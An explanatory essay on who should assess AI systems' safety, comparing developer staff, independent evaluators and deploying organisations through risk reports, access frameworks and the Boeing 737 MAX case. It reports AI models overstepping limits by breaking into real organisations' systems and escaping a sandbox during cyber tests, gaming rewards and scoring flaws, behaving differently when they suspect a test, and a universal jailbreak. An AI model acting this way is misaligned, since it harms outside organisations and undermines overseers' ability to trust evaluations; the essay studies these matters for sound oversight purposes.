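# Who should evaluate an AI system's safety and performance: the developer's staff, independent outsiders or the organisations that deploy it

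## What a safety rating is and who can give one

Before a company releases an AI system, and for as long as people use it, someone has to judge what the system can do and how much harm it might cause. The company's managers use that judgement to decide whether to release the system and with what protections, and customers and regulators also rely on it. The assessors who make this judgement may work for the developer, for outside bodies such as non-profit evaluators and government institutes, or for organisations that use the system in their work, such as hospitals and banks. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which assessors to trust, and with which parts of the job.

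Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives an idea of what rating a model's safety involves. It covers catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models, including "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A model with a great deal of access inside an organisation, say to write much of its code, might use that access to plant security flaws or sway decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in April called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low".

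Nearly all the people responsible for that word were employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the voluntary rulebook for these reports. Under it, the company's subject experts do the assessment and write the draft, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request an outside review (Anthropic, 2026), but it had not done so when the August report came out.

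Anthropic's decision to raise the rating was close. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it raised the rating out of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages and documents. The review describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

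An evaluation is a single test or measurement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "assessment" for the wider judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim, which can draw on documents and interviews as well as test scores. A safety rating is the level the assessor decides on, such as "low" or "High", and somebody's decision depends on it. In Anthropic's case, the evaluations included tests of whether a model can reason without showing it in its written working. The assessment combined such results into eight claims, the first being that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the rating summed up the assessment in one word.

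People can agree on a safety rating while disagreeing about the reasons for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found several of the eight arguments weak but still endorsed a rating of "low". This was partly because one of the eight puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. People with the same test results can also disagree on the rating, as Anthropic's senior staff apparently did.

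### What hangs on a rating

Under its policy, Anthropic rates the risk that remains after accounting for its safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates capability instead. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in a field such as cybersecurity if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

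A model can therefore rank as Critical for what it could do and still, in its developer's opinion, carry a low risk once safeguards are in place. The Critical grade for OpenAI's Astra changed the terms of its release but didn't prevent it. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI placed the model at Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited rollout two days later.

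Ratings also determine which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic's policy calls for filters on dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass those filters, and tighter security if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Ratings matter for models used only internally too. Anthropic's Model 2 is an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios reports that staff use it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic has no plans to sell it, but the August rating covers it because a model that writes a company's code could do damage even if no customer ever uses it. A hospital or bank choosing a system also has to judge its safety, on a smaller scale, using either someone else's rating or its own.

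Whoever owns a rating scale can change it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that can "significantly help" threat actors, but it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that the company says its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi thought the new wording was reasonable as the main scenario but too narrow as the only one. A reader who sees only "threshold not met" in two successive reports will not know that the threshold changed between them.

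### Whom the assessor answers to

An assessor's reporting line, the chain of managers who decide on pay, promotion and dismissal, is a quick but imperfect guide to what the assessor stands to gain or lose. Reputation, shares and the hope of future access also influence assessors.

The team that built a system has the most direct access to it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models in-house as part of ordinary research, including Model 2. Builders can examine the training data, the code and the failed runs, and can ask colleagues why they made strange decisions. This access matters because a safety assessment can require a great deal of information. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) recounts that the 2025 pilot report took six months and information from hundreds of people. Insiders still don't see everything. Anthropic's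 October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator concedes that the company's monitoring does not cover every deployment, internal or external, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Builders also stand to gain a lot from a favourable rating. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts Anthropic's initial valuation at its November 2026 share offering at $1.5 trillion. An accident would hurt the same people badly, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the reward for a launch comes sooner.

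A developer can also have some of its staff check the others' work. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team wrote a separate internal review and could read every passage that Anthropic had redacted from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). Such reviewers see almost as much as the builders and have less pride invested in the argument they are reviewing, but they share an employer and an interest in its success. Banks go further by having the head of internal audit report to the board or its audit committee, so that a chief executive cannot simply remove an auditor over an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's policy mostly stops short of such board oversight, requiring the board to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway.

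Rival developers have the skills of insiders but work for a different company. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed for the purpose, and published the results. A rival sees little beyond the model's behaviour. It might be harsh because it could profit from a bad finding, or tactful because it knows its own models will be tested next.

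The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a non-profit that has tested models since GPT-4 in 2023. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. The information it gets varies widely. It tested several DeepSeek models after release with no help from the company, while its review of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's reputation depends on its candour, but it also needs developers to keep giving it access for much of its work.

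Unlike most private bodies, government institutes know about classified threats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. AISI's staff have no sales to protect, but they work for a government that may want AI companies to invest in the country, and their early access to models depends largely on those companies' cooperation.

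The last possible evaluator is the deployment partner, the organisation that puts the system to use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked a warning tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, against the records of patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. A hospital can see its own patients, its own staff and what happened after each alert, which no developer can. It usually can't see how the supplier built the tool. The hospital bears the harm if the tool fails, but managers who have already paid for a system may be reluctant to learn that it doesn't work.

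The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, holds that outside assessments complement internal ones and do not replace them, because insiders know their systems deeply and outsiders bring fresh methods. This division of labour is sensible, but it also leaves the final judgement with the Forum's members.

### Getting at what a model can do

The crudest way to test whether a model can break into a practice computer network is to type the problem into a chat window and read the reply. A better test puts the model in a harness, software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. The same model may fail the first test and pass the second. Elicitation means drawing out the model's strongest performance through the harness, the prompts and the computing budget, and it can change the result a lot. OpenAI cites a cyber exercise in which AISI raised the budget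 from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the largest budget, so a model that fails such a test might have passed with a larger budget.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

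So far the assessor of the practice network has needed only black-box access, which means seeing the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access would also show the assessor the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the signals inside it as it runs). The assessor could then look for activations that mark the network as fake, even if the model's output doesn't mention this.

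Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, lie somewhere in between. The evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might lead to the model's retraining or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway, which is somewhat reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, the traces contained clear signs that the model had identified the exercise as an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. An assessor who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the result.

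### The model and the system around it

Customers usually get a model as part of a deployed system, with its own filters, monitoring, instructions, tools and users. A safety rating of either the model or the system can be badly wrong if applied to the other.

Anthropic's rating changed partly because of incidents described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released models. The incidents are serious evidence about how the models behave, but they do not establish whether a paying customer could get the same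 behaviour from the product.

The August report also disclosed a failure of the opposite kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, rather than the very low it published at the time. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have caught this, because the fault was in how one part of the company had set it up.

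People disagree about who should give the rating: the developer's employees, who can see the most and have the most at stake; outsiders, who see what the developer lets them see; or the organisations that deploy the system and bear the consequences. They also disagree about how well an assessor should know the system and the people who made it. Time inside a company teaches an assessor where to look, but it may also make finding fault awkward. This is the worry about "embedded" assessors, who are outsiders with employee-like access. The same model may also be used in thousands of hospitals, banks and offices, each with its own settings and users, so someone has to work out how to judge it in places no single assessor will ever visit.

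## The case for assessment by the developer's own staff

Developers of the most capable models generally want their own staff to do the core of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members usually divide the work. Internal teams first assess whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and, if it has, whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders can help at either stage by checking the staff's work, testing the model with their own methods or supplying expertise the company lacks. They don't replace the internal process, though, and the Forum thinks a developer should give them only the information they need.

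The arrangement suits the Forum's members, but the practical reasons for it would still apply to a developer with nothing to hide.

### What staff can see and change

Staff can test a model from its first checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, while outsiders usually receive it when it is nearly finished. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began. An outsider testing the finished model might have spotted the same notes but could only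 have reported them, and correcting the behaviour at that stage would probably have set training back by much more than three days.

Staff also know what a model was trained on, which affects what a test result means. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. People post collections of animal drawings in that language online, and the model may have learned from them in training, which would make its drawing less impressive. Only someone who can search the training data can check whether it contained such drawings. Bucknall and colleagues also quote Anthropic staff on an early audit by ARC, the organisation from which METR grew. After reading the final report, the staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying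 behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' method.

Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share much of what it knows and let the outsiders work alone, even if the outsiders spend time rediscovering what the staff already knew. That seems right for anything written down, but it is harder to hand over an engineer's memory of which training run went wrong, or a product team's sense of how customers will use the model.

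The developer's staff also have more time. They can test for months, while Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for several leading developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Staff also have the records to hand when something goes wrong. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three break-ins by the next, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside assessor would have needed Anthropic's permission to begin the search.

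The same episode is also the best evidence against relying on staff alone. The July search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, after coming across more transcripts while assembling material for METR to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had also said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In its audits before release, Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but for several weeks the only detailed account of the incidents was a mistaken one from the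 company responsible for the models.

Staff who have the power to fix a problem may not use it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults, including tasks that a model could cheat on. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

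### Moving assessors out of the builders' reporting line

A developer can keep most of the advantages of internal assessment while separating the assessors from the people whose work they judge. The Frontier Model Forum says that employees can do open-ended testing, which outsiders usually do, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that made the first assessment. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, which reviewed the 2025 sabotage report, comes close to this arrangement.

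Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues for a more formal separation in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He borrows corporate auditing's scheme of three "lines". The first is the people who build and run the product. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the builders but answer to management. The third is internal audit, which answers to the board, as it does in banks.

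Schuett's auditors would mostly examine how the company manages risk rather than test its models. They might check, for example, whether teams had run every evaluation that the safety policy requires and whether the results had reached the people deciding on a launch. They would report on risks directly to the board, without going through the executives, and worried employees could bring concerns to them. Schuett concedes that audits slow things down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors are only useful if they can recognise bad practice. The board also has its own interest in the company's success, so reporting to it may offer little protection when the whole company wants to launch.

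Aviation has gone further by letting a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Since 2009 it has let Boeing run a unit of employees who could approve much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. By the late 2010s the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA had previously appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly, but under the new system Boeing chose them and its managers supervised them. The justification was much like the Forum's, that the people who design an aircraft know it best.

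Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign regulators, reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did certification work as representatives of the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transport committee, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that representatives had kept important information from the FAA, including a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond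 to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The survey measured what people felt, not how often pressure changed a finding. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and had contributed to aviation's safety record. But the transport department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements still did not give the representatives enough independence. By then Congress had given the FAA the power to approve each new representative and had banned supervisors from interfering with their work. An expert panel nevertheless reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers could retaliate against representatives through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

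AI developers' internal reviewers are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives were, because they generally have no regulator to back them and no legal duty to report to one. The Boeing case suggests that giving assessors a separate title and a formal duty is not enough while the company's managers control their careers. It doesn't discredit internal assessment, which aviation still depends on.

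### What outside access puts at risk

The developers' strongest reason for limiting outsiders' access is security. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluators, on what could go wrong when a developer opens a model to outside testers. In the resulting access-risk matrix, they rate a risk "high" if the access would be a main route to the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it.

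| What the outsider can do | Harms for which Hurel and colleagues rate the risk high |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Getting round the model's safeguards |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering; getting round safeguards; real-world misuse; access that outlasts the test |
| See the training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure |
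| See test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| See or change system settings | None |
| Use tools connected to the model | Access that outlasts the test |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test |

Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could alter the model for everyone who uses it later. Prompts and test results carry the least risk overall, but a competitor with enough of a model's answers can train an imitation, and an attacker could use a list of its known weaknesses. Research access has also led to leaks, which a developer can't reverse. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network.

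Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are rough, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google supported the project. A bigger limitation for deciding who should assess AI systems is that the matrix covers only outsiders, so it can't show whether a visiting tester is riskier than an employee with the same access. Employees can also pose a risk. The paper cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets, and Anthropic says it has been reducing the number of its own accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights.

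Still, METR's experience shows that the worry about outsiders is reasonable. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model could see its answers, that they referred to it by an animal codename, and that they could reach most systems only from approved devices. The following month, a thief stole one of METR's access keys. As METR (2026) disclosed in August, a researcher had put an app on a personal server, where a flaw switched off the login check. Over three weeks the thief ran up about $600,000 of usage on a developer's public models. METR was slow to notice because its legitimate tests also use the models heavily, and because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no spending limit.

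In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. At the time, a bug in METR's website could have exposed unpublished test data, including data from sensitive models that had got into the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it calls both near-misses. Internal barriers limited the damage in March, since the researcher involved in that incident had no access to anything sensitive. But an evaluator that works with several rival developers is an attractive target, because a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

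Developers can reduce the risk without excluding outsiders. They can have assessors work on site, as METR and Redwood Research staff did for six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific (2026). Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and secure computing environments that block exports. But these measures let the developer watch the assessors work, and assessors have confidential information of their own.

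Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the developer and the assessor each need information that the other wants to keep private. A developer may want to watch a test to be sure that the assessor stays within the agreed limits, but it can then learn the questions and later train a model to answer them. For this reason the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept the fully private set back. If the questions concern national security, the assessor may not be allowed to show them to the developer at all.

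A neutral intermediary could watch both sides and tell each only what it needs to know, but the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptography might one day prove that a developer had not recorded a test, though in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that could do this. Researchers had already run a private evaluation on a protected chip, but it could handle only simple benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the assessor. For now, both sides mostly have to rely on contracts and trust.

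### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, many of which involved outside firms. The cases differ in who ran the test and what went wrong, so they are weaker evidence for keeping dangerous tests in-house than they first appear.

In Anthropic's four cases, the company was evaluating its own models with its own instructions, in environments that Irregular had built and that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until the July review. It also says either could have prevented the incidents with better checks beforehand or live monitoring. Irregular accepts that it unintentionally left internet access on. In one scenario, it had also invented a company whose name turned out to match a real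 website, and some models targeted the real site.

Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations too, and CyberScoop identified OpenAI's model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular traced the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same fault. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test Irregular ran in May, according to Willison (2026). Models from four developers had therefore broken into outside systems during one contractor's tests. If each developer had built its own test environment, a mistake like this would probably have affected only one of them.

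The case at the UK's AISI had a different cause. The institute was running its own test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, without the usual cyber safeguards, and had deliberately given the model internet access. Control over how the model used that access failed, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet, as AISI reported on 4 August.

The best-known breach of the summer, though, happened during OpenAI's own internal testing. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No contractor had left a connection open. Testing in-house doesn't prevent accidents when a capable model is running without its normal safeguards and its test environment has a security flaw.

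Bringing in an outside firm adds the danger that each side will assume the other has checked the setup. The same thing can happen between departments of one company, as it apparently did when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for months on its contractors' platforms. Accidents like these are also hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It admits that its big security effort in the spring overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

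Anthropic paused outside testers' cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules that its own staff must also follow. Under these rules, testers should keep the environment offline by default and check that it is offline before every evaluation. They should tell the model what it may not do, not just that it has no internet connection, and a live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably stop a run once the model oversteps its limits.

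## The case for assessment by independent outsiders

While preparing material for METR, Anthropic's staff found the break-in that their July search had missed. Supporters of outside assessment would expect this, since people check their own records more carefully when someone else is about to read them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for outside assessment in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims against confidential evidence, much as accountants check a company's books before investors rely on them.

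Supporters of outside assessment argue that developers have a conflict of interest. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are also trying to beat their rivals to market, and a safety team working under them may feel pressure to test less or approve a launch early. Brundage and colleagues think that even an internal audit team that doesn't report to the model's builders, like the one Schuett proposes, isn't independent enough to reassure the public on its own.

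Honest staff can also make mistakes as a group, because people in a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves and talk each other out of warnings. Outsiders bring different skills and fewer loyalties, and some evidence suggests that they help. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. An assessor who works with several developers can also pass on good practice and notice when one of them has fallen behind.

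The public also can't judge much of the evidence about an AI system for itself. Some of it should stay secret, such as detailed scenarios for biological attacks, and much of the rest makes sense only to an expert. Even if developers published a lot more, customers, insurers and voters would still need someone they trust to interpret it for them. Without such a person, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and buyers can't tell the two apart. This argument holds even if the developer's staff are honest and their rating is right.

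Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and other assessors helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and their organisations would get more work if companies followed its advice. A government body, the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), had earlier made a more modest case. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents independent tests as a way to check companies' claims, help developers improve their safeguards and help governments prepare for new risks. But it describes the science as too young for any outsider to certify that a system is safe.

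### Judging a company by its documents

Outsiders can assess developers without special access by reading what they publish. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

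This kind of grading works well for holding companies to their promises. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if they approach certain danger levels. Anyone can check this by comparing the old policies with the new ones, but it is much harder to tell from a policy whether staff follow it. Companies also earn credit for publishing information, since ten of the index's indicators concern information sharing. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven experts agreed.

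The experts considered evidence up to 3 June 2026. At that point, nobody at Anthropic knew that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems in January, so the experts could not have discovered it by reading. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

### Testing a released model

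Outsiders can learn more by testing the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that compares many developers' models on the same 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Customers would struggle to get that comparison from the developers, who mostly test only their own models and use different methods.

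Testers can prove that a released model has a weakness by attacking it successfully, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The product's filters may hide what the model can do, and limits on requests may leave testers with too few results to draw a conclusion, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The results also come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

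Users and independent researchers sometimes find faults that nobody had planned to test for, but they may be afraid to report them. A developer's rules against misuse can also apply to people who try to bypass a filter in good faith, and researchers worry about losing their accounts or facing legal action. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing a practice from cybersecurity, where companies commonly tell researchers how to report flaws responsibly. METR learned of the bug in its own website from a researcher who reported it responsibly.

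Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they disclose flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this protection now, without a new law, by publishing what testing they allow and promising not to retaliate. Some also pay for reports. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a bounty scheme that covers catastrophic risks. However, flaw reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people rarely report attempts that found nothing.

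### Testing before release and without safeguards

Some developers let selected outsiders test a model before its release, when a bad result could still change the decision. Often they don't allow much time. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The AI Security Institute has described three tiers of testing that it was working towards:

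- Light tests are automated and take a few days, plus time to check and report the results.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual elicitation and some work by human experts.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks and may include trials of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help than without it.

An assessor with less than a week has time only for the light tier of testing. AISI warns that such tests have low accuracy and give little confidence that the model has shown its best performance. The assessor can therefore report signs of a dangerous ability but shouldn't claim that one is absent.

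A developer can make the tests more informative by switching off its filters or supplying a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The assessor can then estimate what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and compare results with and without them to see how much they contribute. The model's written reasoning can also reveal whether a poor answer came from inability or unwillingness. These tests can support a claim about how capable the model is, but the assessor has to test separately how often a real attacker would get past the safeguards.

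Assessments also depend on the model behaving normally during a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that assessors can no longer assume this. It cites an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions, such as withholding information, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

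### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it suspects a test. Anthropic's staff examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but this appeared in its written reasoning in only 0.8%. When staff suppressed the activity associated with this suspicion in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An assessor who could read only the models' written output would have missed most of this.

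The figures are only as reliable as Anthropic's methods for detecting suspicion, which are new. Outsiders would need similar access to check them, which is the best reason for Apollo's main request. Apollo wants outside assessors to get whatever access the developer's own assessors had, unless the developer shows that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. At minimum, it wants them to have the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). If a developer can make a model less suspicious of tests, outsiders should be able to use the same method.

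Apollo would benefit from the access it is asking for, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. If staff had to look inside a model to reach their rating, an outsider who can only exchange messages with it cannot confirm that rating. However, the access Apollo requests includes changing a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the most dangerous kind of access. Apollo suggests using isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to future research.

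Access to a model's internals can help evaluators tell whether the model recognises a test or is hiding an ability, but not whether the right filters are running on every platform or what managers do with a worrying result.

### How much access is enough

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI already calls for outside assessors to have "appropriate" access, but it does not define the term. It could refer to "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each.

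The lowest level, AL1, gives black-box access and minimal information about the model, which might do for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. AL2 gives "grey-box" access, a limited view of the internals, and substantial information. The assessor might see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, which makes the results less subject to chance. AL2 would suit a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and is for a dramatic advance in capabilities or a release that depends on the results.

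Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate questions, because more of one doesn't make up for too little of another. An assessor with full access to the model's internals for three days may learn less than one with only a chat interface for a month. An outsider who knows how the developer ran its own tests can also look for what those tests missed.

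The match between these levels and the code's wording is only a proposal, and Apollo wants a stricter standard in which "state of the art" includes fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access and therefore place it in AL3, though they accept that the standards may change over time. If regulators adopted Apollo's reading, developers would have to give evaluators much deeper access to their models to meet the same wording.

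### How much an audit can promise

Assessors with excellent access to one model can still be wrong about the company. When Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms, an outsider who tested the public product could have found every filter working. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from an unrepresentative part. An auditor might examine the flagship model while staff use a riskier one internally, or test a set-up that the company changes a week later. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that hold its models exposed.

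The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how many of these errors an audit can rule out. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditors get | What could still escape them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, including versions without safeguards, and some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the paperwork; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
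| AAL-2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, partial access to internals, and interviews with staff in several departments | Problems in places they didn't sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision | Highly sophisticated deception; tampering with the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
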